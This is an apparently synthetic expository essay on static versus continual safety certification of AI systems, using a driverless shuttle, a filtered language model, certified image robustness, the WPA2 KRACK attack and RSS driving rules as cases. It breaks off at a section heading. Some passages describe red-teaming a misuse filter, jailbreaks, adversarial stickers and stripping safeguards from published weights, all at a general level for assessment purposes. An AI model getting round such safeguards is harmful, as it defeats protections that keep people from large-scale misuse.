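# Static and continual safety assessment of AI systems under untested operating conditions

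## Certificates, operating conditions and threat models

Safety assessment means judging whether a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Aviation, nuclear power and the railways have settled methods for it, some of them decades old. Engineers and regulators are still working out how far those methods apply to systems built on artificial intelligence (AI), such as driverless vehicles and chat assistants. An assessment usually produces a certificate, which in the broad sense is any formal statement by a developer, an outside assessor or a public authority that a given version of a system is acceptably safe under stated conditions.

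Static safety assessment takes place once, before release, and its result stands until someone changes the system itself. Continual assessment goes on after release and can change or withdraw the earlier result. The difference matters because systems in use meet conditions that no test covered, and these can lie well inside the range for which a system is approved. Specialists disagree on whether a certificate should ever count as final. Meanwhile, driverless vehicles are coming into use. In June 2026 the United Nations adopted the first global rules for driverless systems, which require manufacturers to run audited safety management systems over a driving system's full life cycle (UN News, 2026). Three months later Borrás (2026), in *Zürich Airport deploys L4 autonomous shuttle*, described two fully automated electric buses running on the airport's grounds with no human monitor.

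### The traditional sequence

Operating conditions are the circumstances in which people use a system, such as the weather, light, place, traffic and kinds of user. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions for which it has approval. Traditional safety engineering starts by defining this domain. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) illustrates the steps with a lorry on a freeway. Engineers first ask what could go wrong within the domain. For instance, a car cuts in from the left and the lorry hits something or leaves the road, with results that range from damaged property to death. Someone then has to decide how much risk society will accept (Dietterich's figure is one death in 10⁸ hours). Engineers turn the answers into requirements, divide these among subsystems and components, and add safeguards such as redundant parts.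 Verification, validation and certification follow, then release and maintenance.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, define a hazard as a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. Engineers try to eliminate each hazard or, if they can't, reduce its effects. In the paper's example of fire, designers who cannot remove every source of ignition and fuel install a suppression system, and must then analyse what happens when that system fails. Each round of design can introduce new hazards, and engineers must return to the requirements for each one.

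In Bloomfield and Rushby's usage, verification means comparing one description of the system with another, checking the specification against the requirements and the finished product against the specification. In principle, people can do this with perfect accuracy. Validation means judging whether meeting the requirements would keep the system safe in its surroundings. This judgment cannot be exact, because it depends on what the engineers know about the world. A vehicle can therefore pass every verification step and still be dangerous if the people who wrote its requirements never thought of the situation it is in.

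Static assessment stops at certification. Maintenance, the last step on Dietterich's list, means making sure that all components still perform at the required levels, for example that the brakes have not worn and the cameras are clean. This checks whether the system still matches its design, but not whether the design still suits the streets, where the city may since have added a tram line.

### The parts of a certificate

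Written out in full, a certificate has this form:

> For version *v*, for every condition in domain *D* and every attack in class *A*, given assumptions *M*, the probability of harm is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ.

In symbols, P(harm | *v*, *d*, *a*, *M*) ≤ ε for all *d* in *D* and all *a* in *A*. Real certificates tend to scatter these parts over several documents and leave some unstated. Among recent proposals, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on software agents that run on language models, is a close match. It uses contracts in which a guarantee holds with a given probability if the environment satisfies an assumption. It also discusses an earlier scheme that attaches a confidence level of 1 − δ to such a contract.

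A hypothetical driverless shuttle, approved for dry city streets in daylight, illustrates the parts. To keep the example realistic, the figures below come from the original text of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which the Commission has since amended.

The **version** *v* covers whatever shapes the vehicle's behaviour: the software release, the sensors and the maps. The European rules provide an identification number for the software relevant to the approval, and the vehicle's data record must show which software was present at each recorded event. This link is needed to tell which certificate an accident counts against.

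**Domain.** For the shuttle, *D* covers a mapped district, a dry road surface and the hours between sunrise and sunset. The manufacturer sets such limits, and under the European rules the vehicle itself must recognise them, including rain, snow, fog, light intensity, time of day and lane markings. If it starts to rain partway along the route, the shuttle must stop in the safest possible place. Even if the shuttle can physically drive in drizzle, every later guarantee in the certificate lapses outside the domain, a rule Bensalem and colleagues state for their own scheme.

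The boundary of an operating domain is hard to define. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, split a domain into a set of parameters with their ranges and a set of relations among those parameters. For example, the shuttle's speed might range from 0 to 30 km/h, with a lower maximum when the sun is in its cameras. Experts can often state the ranges but have more trouble with the relations, especially where these depend on something as complicated as weather, so the domain they write down is incomplete.

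Christensen and colleagues therefore build the domain from recorded data. Each recorded condition *xᵢ* receives a bell-shaped function αᵢ, which equals 1 at that point and falls towards 0 with distance. The combined value for a new condition *x* is α(*x*) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(*x*)), and *x* counts as inside the domain if α(*x*) reaches a set threshold. Experts then don't have to guess at the relations. But a quantity that nobody recorded has no axis in the space, so two situations that differ only in that quantity, such as a dry street with and without fallen leaves, count as one condition.

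**Threat class.** *A* is the defined family of attacks or hazards that the certificate covers. It is based on a threat model, a written account of who or what could cause harm, by what means and with what resources. For the shuttle, much of *A* is ordinary traffic, and the European rules set numerical limits for parts of it. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian crossing at up to 5 km/h or a cyclist crossing at up to 15 km/h. If the pedestrian runs and a collision becomes unavoidable, the vehicle may switch to reducing the harm, provided the manufacturer can show that this is safer.

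Other members of *A* are deliberate attackers. Someone may break into the shuttle's software, or put a small sticker on a traffic sign so that the image classifier misreads it, an attack that Bloomfield and Rushby mention. In both cases the attacker exploits a vulnerability, meaning a weakness that an attack or an unusual situation can turn into harm. Deliberate attacks need different reasoning from accidental hazards. Rain falls equally often whether or not the shuttle copes with it, so an assessor can estimate how often the shuttle will encounter rain and weigh the risk. An attacker who finds one sign that works will use it again, and may tell others. Past frequency is then a poor guide to future attacks, so the certificate's claim has to hold literally "for every attack".

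Institutions have mostly kept safety and security apart. The European rules define functional safety, which concerns malfunctions, and operational safety, which concerns problems that arise without any fault, such as a missed detection in fog. A separate UN regulation covers protection against unauthorised access. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases and security cases have also historically been separate domains. This division can mislead, because a threat class built around unauthorised access could easily omit the sticker, which requires no access to the vehicle.

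**Assumptions.** *M* contains what the assessor takes for granted, chiefly the environment model (also called a world model), which is the description of the outside world that a safety argument or proof relies on. When the shuttle turns into a road with priority traffic, the European calculation of a safe gap assumes that an approaching driver reacts within 1.5 seconds, and sets 3 m/s² as the hardest braking the shuttle may force on that driver. A driver who is looking at a phone may react later than that. The certificate never covered this case, so it has not been proved wrong, but the passengers are still at risk. Bloomfield and Rushby regard identifying such assumptions as often the most difficult and fault-prone part of the whole engineering effort. Assumptions in *M* can also be harder to check during operation than the conditions in *D*, because the shuttle can measure rain and stop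 but has no sensor for the attention of other drivers.

ε is the ceiling on residual risk, the risk that remains after the engineers have dealt with the known hazards. The European text gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative figure. At that rate, two shuttles that each run twelve hours a day would cause about one death in 1,100 years, and ten thousand shuttles would cause about four deaths a year. The ceiling also depends on what counts as harm. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis obstructed emergency crews, and a count of collision deaths would miss all of them.

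δ is a separate quantity. ε describes the shuttle, δ the evidence about it. With δ at 0.05, the assessor has used a method that would set the ceiling too low in at most one case in twenty. How much testing such a pair of numbers requires is a question of statistics, and the answer is discouraging for very small ε.

### A language model with a misuse filter

The same form also fits systems that are not vehicles. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could, without safeguards, give real help to someone planning large-scale harm. One filter screens each request, another screens the answer, and the developer suspends or bans the accounts of users who keep trying to get such help. The right-hand column below follows this example.

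| Part | Shuttle | Language model with a misuse filter |
|---|---|---|
| Version *v* | One software release on one type of vehicle | The assistant and its filters, which the developer updates every 24 hours |
| Domain *D* | Dry streets, daylight, mapped district | Any request that reaches the developer's service through an account with identity checks |
| Threat class *A* | Traffic hazards and listed forms of tampering | Attempts by novices with less than $30,000, along one route to harm |
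| Assumptions *M* | Other drivers react and brake as modelled | Testers are more competent than the novices; the model behaves in tests as it does in use |
| Ceiling ε | 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour | Expected harm below a threshold *T* |
| Confidence 1 − δ | For example, 95% | Deliberately cautious estimates at each step |

To estimate the risk, specialists write a set of harmful requests, and a red team (people whom the developer pays to defeat the safeguards) tries to get them answered. Each member's work gives a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. From these curves and estimates of how long a novice would persist, the developer calculates the risk that the protected assistant adds compared with a world without it. The European rules also use a comparison. Under them, a vehicle's risk is unreasonable if it exceeds that of manual driving in comparable service.

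The domain narrows the assessment far less here than it does for the shuttle, because users can type anything, while a street is either wet or dry. The assessment therefore depends mostly on the threat class, which adversaries can easily exceed. A novice who obtains a ready-made jailbreak (text that gets past the safeguards) still has a novice's budget but gains some of an expert's capability. Clymer and colleagues allow for this by having the red team search black markets and social media as real users would. They also accept that safeguards can lose effectiveness after release as the pool of adversaries grows, so the risk can rise while *v* stays the same.

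Some language models can be certified without a filter. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes safety arguments based on inability, where the model lacks the skill to do the damage, from those based on control measures. A filter is a control measure, and an argument that relies on one depends much more on the attacker.

### The safety case

A certificate gives only a conclusion, and the reasoning behind it is in the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. According to Feakins and colleagues, British regulators formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965, and they later spread to other sectors. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley, describes the safety case as central to the draft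 UN rules on driverless vehicles.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists scope, objectives, arguments and evidence as the four components of a safety case. In terms of the certificate, the scope contains *v*, *D* and *M*, the objectives contain ε, and the arguments and evidence are the grounds for whatever confidence the assessor has. The paper's sketch of a case for a highly capable general-purpose model sets the limit at a probability of 10⁻⁷ per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The number matches the shuttle's, but the unit is different. The sketch's assumptions allow for only one year of expected improvement from better prompting and supporting software, after which the developer must prepare a new case.

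In the shuttle's safety case, the top claim would be that the vehicle meets its ceiling of 10⁻⁷. Narrower claims would support it, for example that the shuttle detects rain in time to stop, each with its own test results. The format does not guarantee quality. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that only confirms what the developer already believes. They also insist that a safety case should accompany a system from early development to decommissioning, and criticise much of the work on frontier AI for concentrating on release.

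### Why learned systems strain the scheme

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, classical assurance requires near-complete understanding of how the critical components work. A neural network learns its behaviour from data by adjusting millions or even billions of numerical weights, and nobody can read the reasons for a decision from those weights. Verification is also harder, because it compares the product with a specification, and for a component that recognises pedestrians, the only specification is often the training data.

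The problem extends to the environment model. A driverless car builds its model of the street largely with learned components, and any safety check on its next move relies on that model. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking with a bicycle. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that in the last 5.6 seconds before impact, the car's software classified the victim variously as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and unknown, and never established a trajectory. Even a perfect braking rule would not have helped with such input. One remedy they suggest is to restrict the domain. A shuttle on a dedicated track, for example, does not need sophisticated perception, though it is also less useful.

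Another weakness of statistical guarantees for learned systems, noted by Dietterich, is that they hold only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. The certificate covers every condition in *D*, but a test score is an average over the conditions in the sample. If low sun makes up 1% of the shuttle's hours and all of its fatal errors occur then, the average error rate can equal ε while the rate in low sun is a hundred times higher. If the shuttle moves to a route that runs west every evening, the average no longer describes its error rate, even though it has never left its approved domain.

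Ordinary traffic can do the same. Dietterich cites AdvSim, a method that takes a recorded drive and alters the paths of nearby vehicles in simulation to make the driving software perform as badly as possible. This raised collisions by 376%. Dietterich notes that such scenes are much rarer in normal driving. A certificate for every condition in the domain still has to cover any that fall inside it.

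Finally, versions change quickly. Traditional engineers separate critical parts from the rest, which helps them confine the effects of a change, but retraining a network can alter behaviour unrelated to the reason for retraining. Read strictly, a certificate for *v* lapses with each update, so the developer in Clymer and colleagues' example would need a new one every day. Freezing the filter until an assessor has finished would leave known jailbreaks working. Their safety case avoids this problem by covering a procedure as well as a product. The developer undertakes to keep testing, and to correct the deployment within a month of finding that risk is climbing towards the threshold.

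## Whether a certificate should be final

Four kinds of finding can call an issued certificate into question, and each requires a different response. Suppose the approved version of the shuttle, on a dry street in daylight, repeatedly hits pedestrians who cross at an ordinary walking pace. This failure is inside the certified class, so the certificate was false from the start. The authority should withdraw it, look for the error in the proof or the tests, and recheck every other certificate that relies on the same method.

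One counterexample refutes a claim about every case, but a claim that a death rate is within a ceiling is harder to refute because it allows for some deaths. The fleet of ten thousand shuttles would average 4.4 deaths a year if its rate were exactly at the European ceiling, and it would have ten or more in about one year in seventy by chance. An authority that sees ten deaths in the first year therefore has good reason, though not proof, to think the true rate is above the ceiling.

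If the threat class contained only traffic hazards and software break-ins, a sticker that makes the shuttle misread a traffic sign falls outside it. The certificate is still true, but it is no longer enough to justify running the shuttle. The assessor has to widen the class and assess the shuttle against the new attack. In the meantime, the operator may need a temporary safeguard, such as a map of sign locations. Treating the certificate as false would lead engineers to look for an error that isn't there and discard sound results about pedestrians and cyclists.

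An assumption can also fail to hold, for example if drivers on some road take longer to react than the shuttle's gap calculation allows. The certificate then no longer applies on that road. The operator can avoid the road, or the assessor can recalculate with a longer reaction time, which gives a larger gap.

Lastly, the developer may change the system, so that the certificate no longer describes it. How much of the old evidence carries over depends on the method. Test mileage may not carry over at all. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driving technology company Mobileye, estimates that a car would need about 30 billion miles of testing to support a claim of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. According to the paper, if a single line of the planning software then changes, testing has to start again, because nobody can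 know whether the change has introduced a fault.

Static assessment reopens only when the system changes. The other findings can arise even when the shuttle hasn't changed, so someone has to be looking for them.

### A guarantee that later attacks cannot refute

Some certificates are final within their stated terms, including some in image recognition. An attacker can usually make a neural network misclassify an image by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Many proposed defences seemed to work until stronger attacks broke them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove a guarantee that does not depend on the attacker's skill.

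Their method starts from any classifier *f* and builds a second classifier *g*. To classify an image *x*, *g* makes many copies of it and adds random noise to each, shifting every pixel value by an amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. It runs *f* on the copies and returns the most frequent answer. Let *p*A be the probability that *f* gives this answer on a noisy copy, and *p*B the probability of the runner-up. Then *g* gives the same answer for every altered image whose distance from *x* is less than

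> R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)).

Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the center of the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) about −2.326. With σ = 0.5, *p*A = 0.99 and *p*B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

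Cohen and colleagues base their proof on the worst case. Altering the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one. Of all the classifiers that give the right answer on 99% of the old cloud, the one that does worst on the new cloud divides the space in two along a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For a change of size 0.5, even this classifier would still give the original answer on about 91% of the copies. The share falls to one half at 1.16, and the majority answer cannot change before that point. The proof does not depend on how *f* works or how the attacker found the alteration, so this limit also holds for future attacks.

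A certificate still has a small chance of being wrong, because nobody can calculate *p*A exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accept a 0.1% chance that the stated radius is too large. If someone found a successful alteration inside the radius, the certificate for that image would be false, because of either an estimation error or a programming error.

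The radius is small compared with everyday changes to an image. A change of size 1.16 could alter 100 pixel values by about 30 steps each on the usual 0 to 255 scale. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, and brightening all of them by a single step gives a distance of about 1.5. A sticker of 20 by 20 pixels that changes each value by half the scale gives a distance of about 17. Rotating the picture by a few degrees, moving the camera or adding fog alters many pixels at once, so these changes generally fall outside the radius too. The smoothed classifier may well give the same answer after some of them, but the certificate is no reason to expect it. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the same evidence cannot support a larger radius, because for any change beyond *R*, some classifier with the same probabilities would change its answer.

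Even inside the radius, the certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, and that answer may be wrong. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5 was right on 57% of the test images, and both right and certified to a radius of 1.0 on 37%. In use, *g* works from a limited number of noisy copies and abstains if the vote is close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can stay just inside the radius and still force it to abstain most of the time. Repeated abstentions hardly matter for a photo album, but they are a problem for a vehicle in front of a stop sign, and the certificate does not rule them out.

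### How attackers got round a proved protocol

Wi-Fi security shows what can happen when people rely on such a guarantee for years. WPA2, the protocol that protected practically all secure Wi-Fi networks in 2017, has two parts. A four-message handshake gives a phone and a router a fresh secret key, and an encryption layer uses the key to scramble the data. Researchers had proved each part secure. According to Vanhoef's *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, nobody had found a weakness in the handshake in its 14-year lifetime before he broke it. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a post on a cryptography blog, discusses how the attack was possible despite a formal proof.

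The phone installs the new key when it receives the third message, and confirms this with the fourth. Radio messages often get lost, so if no confirmation arrives, the router sends the third message again and the phone installs the same key a second time. This resets the counter the phone uses to number its data packets. An attacker within radio range can cause the reset deliberately by blocking the confirmation.

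The counter matters because WPA2 encrypts a packet by combining it with a stream of random-looking bits, which the phone computes from the key and the packet's number. If two packets P₁ and P₂ have the same number under the same key, the phone encrypts both with the same stream S. The attacker records P₁ ⊕ S and P₂ ⊕ S, where ⊕ means comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. Applying ⊕ to the two recordings cancels S and leaves P₁ ⊕ P₂. Many packets have standard contents, so the attacker often knows P₁ and can then read P₂.

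The attack does not contradict the proof of the handshake. The proof showed that the key stays secret and that each side can confirm the other's identity, and both remain true throughout the attack. The formal model did not include when, or how often, a device installs the key, so the attack was outside the class that the proof covered. The attack also broke an assumption of the encryption layer, which is secure only if no packet number repeats under the same key. Nobody had proved that the handshake and the encryption were secure in combination. *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, a post by Galois, a company that works on such proofs, describes the result as a total loss of the privacy that the protocol attempts to guarantee.

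Manufacturers could repair the flaw by making each device install a key only once, and a repaired phone still worked with an old router. The discovery did not invalidate any of the theorems, but the Wi-Fi Alliance, the industry body that certifies Wi-Fi products, planned to add a laboratory test for the flaw that new products would have to pass.

### The case for finality

"Final" can mean that a result stays true, or that it remains a sufficient reason to use the system. The WPA2 proofs stayed true but stopped being a sufficient reason to trust a Wi-Fi network. Anyone who wants certificates to be final needs to argue for the second, stronger meaning, which several considerations seem to support.

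Some problems can be solved permanently if engineers define them narrowly enough. David Manheim (2024), in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, gives the example of microkernels, the small programs at the core of some operating systems. Engineers have proved that certain microkernels can never deadlock or write past the end of a memory buffer, and have set hard limits on their running time. A con artist could still talk an employee out of a password, but Manheim argues that insisting on solving that problem first would only delay work on one that can be solved now.

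This argument is strongest inside a computer, where designers control the boundary of the problem far more than they can on a street. Learned systems add another difficulty, since Go-playing programs have kept losing to new attacks after developers trained them against the old ones.

Proofs also do not expire. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues will still hold in fifty years, whereas the claim that a classifier has withstood all known attacks loses value with each new attack. But a proof shows only that the system is safe if the threat stays within the class it covers and the assumptions hold. Someone must check those conditions today to conclude that the system is safe today, and the result of that check goes out of date.

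Developers also have a practical reason to want finality, since they spend years on a vehicle and need to know which rules it will face. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to fix the numbers in their driving model, such as how hard a driver may assume the car in front will brake, and argue that early agreement would let the industry concentrate its resources. Mobileye has also proposed an industry "safety seal" that would protect manufacturers from liability it considers unwarranted. But a manufacturer with such protection has less reason to report that one of the fixed numbers is wrong. A rule that states in advance which findings reopen an approval and how long the manufacturer has to respond could give investors much of the certainty they need.

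Moving standards also make results hard to compare. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found this problem in the safety reports of language-model developers. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models without saying how often that version refused, and Meta reported tests "without guardrails" in which the models still turned down requests.

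An experiment in the same paper shows how much depends on the threshold. Bowen and colleagues tested four models from 2024 on questions about dangerous chemistry, and measured how often each model complied with 39 requests that a filter had classed as unsafe. GPT-4o scored between 70% and 75% for knowledge and complied with about half of the requests. If the limit for knowledge were 60%, OpenAI would have had to strengthen the safeguards before any release, but if it were 80%, the same model might have been fit for release as it was. If a regulator changed the limit from one year to the next, the two years' verdicts could not be meaningfully compared. This is a reason to keep dated editions of a test and to run the old edition alongside the new one for a time, but it does not require any verdict to be permanent.

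The last argument for a final certificate is that it gives everyone a reason to test thoroughly before release. A developer who knows that an assessor can revise the verdict later is more tempted to release early and let users find the faults. The worry is most serious where nobody can take a system back. A city can recall its shuttles, but once a developer has published the weights of a language model, anyone can keep a copy and, as Bowen and colleagues note, remove the safeguards with further training. An assessor who discovers a danger at that stage can warn people but cannot end it. The sensible response is to require a demanding test before release and to refuse promises of monitoring in place of missing results. Assessment can still continue after release.

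These arguments justify keeping definitions, tests and procedures largely stable, but they do not show that a system should keep its permission to operate after someone discovers a broken assumption or an attack outside the class the certificate covers. A supporter of finality would also have to argue that such discoveries are rare or harmless, and driving is a good test of that claim.

### Proved rules for driverless cars

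A car on a busy motorway, with other cars on all sides, can do nothing to guarantee that none of them will hit it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore aim for a weaker property, namely that the car never causes an accident. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty of care into formulas. It builds on five common-sense rules:

- do not hit someone from behind;
- do not cut in recklessly;
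- treat right of way as something others give, not something to take;
- be careful where visibility is limited;
- avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another.

For a car that follows another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

> d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max),

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may, at worst, still be accelerating at a. Afterwards it brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes at b_max at most. Suppose that both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and take ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car then needs up to 65.4 metres to stop and the front car at least 25, so the safe distance is 40.4 metres.

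The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions goes step by step through time. The rear car starts from a safe distance. If the distance becomes unsafe, the rules require the car to brake after its response time, and the formula ensures that it will stop or regain a safe distance before it hits anything. The same reasoning then applies again from there. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a version of this argument in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, and shows that no collisions occur along the direction of travel. The paper also derives monitors from the formal model to measure how well the model agrees with a simulation, which the proof alone cannot establish.

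If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops after 20 metres, and the rear car may need five metres more than it has. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not hold in this case and that an accident may follow. A larger b_max would cover more cases but require larger gaps. At the extreme, the car would have to treat every vehicle in front as already stationary, which would make normal traffic impossible. Choosing b_max therefore means deciding how much risk to accept, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to make that decision.

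The model makes similar choices about pedestrians. On a residential street, pedestrians have priority, and the model allows for someone standing still to set off in any direction. With a half-second delay and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², that person covers 50 centimetres before stopping, so the car must be able to stay out of a circle of that radius around them. On other roads, the car has priority. If a pedestrian is waiting at a red light, the car may drive past at normal speed because the model assumes the person will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out while there is still a safe distance, the car must brake. If it is too late for that, the car might hit the pedestrian but is not responsible under the model. The model also assumes that a person hidden behind a parked vehicle will not suddenly run into the car's path. If a child does so, the assumption is broken, but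 the theorem about the car remains true.

### The 2024 exchange on provably safe cars

Manheim centred a plan for provably safe cars on RSS. The plan has three layers: a verified microkernel, sensors with known failure rates, and a simple, verified program that lets the neural network drive only within the RSS rules. Manheim wrote that if everyone on the road followed the rules, the cars would *have* accidents only if their sensors were wrong.

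One critic called this obviously false, because the road might be more slippery than the car estimates, or the software might misread the street layout even though each sensor works perfectly. The critic also objected that RSS does not mention pedestrians, but Manheim pointed out that the 2017 paper has a section on them. The critic accepted the correction but found the section cursory, since it in effect assumes that pedestrians follow RSS too, and real pedestrians don't. Another commenter doubted the layer that restrains the neural network, because to be provably safe, it might have to forbid so much that the car could no longer drive well.

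Manheim answered that safety among many people cannot mean that no harm occurs. A system that had to prevent all harm would need control over everyone else. We call human drivers safe if they drive defensively, and we do not blame them when a vandal has removed a stop sign. Manheim still changed "have" to "cause" in the disputed sentence and added a list of exceptions, including pedestrians who jump out away from a crossing, other illegal acts, meteors and lightning.

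Thomas Dietterich, the computer scientist whose account of traditional safety engineering appears in the first section, commented on the post and proposed renaming the whole field "provable safety modulo assumptions". Mathematicians use "modulo" to mean "leaving aside". Researchers would then have to state their assumptions, and could measure progress by how much they shrank them. Manheim liked the idea and added "modulo assumptions" to the title.

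Dietterich objects to the idea of provable safety as well as the wording, and his objection contains the main argument against final certificates. Traditional methods handle known hazards well because they work with the failure rates of components such as brakes. A car that relies on learned perception must also recognise when something is unlike anything in its training data. Its software can do this only if its internal representation of the scene separates unfamiliar things from familiar ones, and Dietterich believes nobody can guarantee this for things not yet seen. He thinks large vision models trained on very varied images are a practical way forward, although using them doesn't prove that a system is safe.

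The car also has the difficult task of predicting what toddlers, dogs and kangaroos will do, along with riders of vehicles that nobody has invented yet. Dietterich concludes that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". Manheim agrees in general, but denies that this affects the narrow task of building cars that do not cause accidents.

The two sides disagree mainly about what a certificate is for. RSS can certify how a car behaves, and such a certificate may well be final, but passengers and regulators also care about outcomes. The European ceiling of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour applies whoever is to blame. To estimate deaths from a car's behaviour, an assessor needs to know how often other people break the rules, and this can change from year to year. If a new kind of electric scooter doubles the number of people who swerve in front of cars, deaths may rise even if every car still obeys RSS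 and every theorem still holds. A proof about conduct can therefore support an approval but cannot make it permanent.

Dietterich also recommends *Engineering a Safer World*, in which Nancy Leveson treats safety as a control problem. A heating system keeps a room at 20 degrees by measuring the temperature and adding heat when an open window cools the room. In Leveson's view, an organisation must similarly keep a system safe against constant disturbances. After releasing the system, it must watch for anomalies and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not), find their causes and change the design accordingly.

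The greatest threat often comes from changes inside the operating organisation, rather than from outside disturbances such as new kinds of road user. Budget cuts, layoffs and staff turnover weaken the teams that do safety work, and Leveson documents that complex systems tend to drift towards higher risk as a result. A certificate for the shuttle may depend, without stating it, on three technicians reading the incident reports every morning. If the operator dismisses two of them, that assumption no longer holds, even though the software and the streets are unchanged. Safety arguments easily leave out assumptions of this kind.

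Proofs are still useful if Leveson is right. In a control system, a proof can settle some questions permanently, which leaves the staff fewer things to watch. A verified microkernel, for instance, needs no daily check for deadlocks. But Leveson's view implies that safety work must continue after certification. The WPA2 case supports this, because the weakness was in a step that nobody had thought to model.

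### Whether a safety case lets testing stop

A related dispute concerns language models. Bowen and colleagues want developers to test each model both without its safeguards, to see what it could do in the worst case, and with them, to see how well they work. One objection they discuss is that tests exist only to support a safety case. On this view, a developer needs only one convincing argument, either that the model lacks dangerous abilities or that it reliably refuses dangerous requests, and "testing can stop" once the tests confirm it.

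Feakins and colleagues accuse Bowen and colleagues, who take their definition of a safety case from a 1997 British Ministry of Defence standard, of attacking a straw man. They reply that the ministry has extensive guidance on managing equipment throughout its life. When armed forces introduce new hardware or software, they keep re-evaluating their plans for possible faults until they retire it. Feakins and colleagues consider continued assessment after release one of the most basic principles of safety engineering. They add that specialists have long criticised safety cases that go unused, which one specialist called "shelf-ware" in 2008.

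Feakins and colleagues are right about the tradition, since nothing in the definition of a safety case implies that a single successful argument ends the need for evidence. But Bowen and colleagues describe that position only to reject it, and they had some reason to think that developers act on it. At the time of their survey, Anthropic mainly reported that its models lacked certain dangerous abilities, and Google stressed that its models refused more often than before. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the misunderstanding may come from the focus on release in recent safety cases for advanced AI. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe to use because of careful decisions throughout their development, not merely because test planes did not crash.

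The two papers also have different reasons for further testing. Bowen and colleagues are mostly concerned with the next model. Even if today's model is harmless, it helps to know whether its safeguards work, because a more capable successor may depend on them. Feakins and colleagues are concerned with the same system over its whole life. A developer could therefore test a model with and without safeguards and publish both results in full, but the assessment would still be static if all the tests took place before release. Bowen and colleagues observe that jailbreaks keep evolving, so tests of the safeguards give only a lower bound on the harm an attacker could do. This is a strong reason to repeat the tests after release, but their recommendations on what to test and report do not include a schedule for doing so.

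## What tests show about conditions that were not tested

A clean test record supports a limit on the failure rate, and the limit depends on how long the record is. Suppose an assessor puts a system through *n* independent trials and it passes all of them. If the true chance of failure in one trial is *p*, the chance of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

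> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded up, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, an assessor can claim with 95% confidence that the system fails in fewer than 0.3% of trials. In terms of the certificate, ε is 3/*n* and δ is 0.05. One failure in the *n* trials raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the assessor needs 58% more trials, with no further failures, to restore the original claim.

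The rule also works for hours of driving. Dietterich's ceiling of one death in 10⁸ hours requires about 3 × 10⁸ hours without a death. Two shuttles that each run twelve hours a day would need 34,000 years. Ten thousand shuttles would need just under seven years, or about 250 days for the European ceiling of 10⁻⁷ per hour. But a fleet that large would already be in service, so the evidence would come only after the release that should have depended on it.

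### How far driverless mileage reaches

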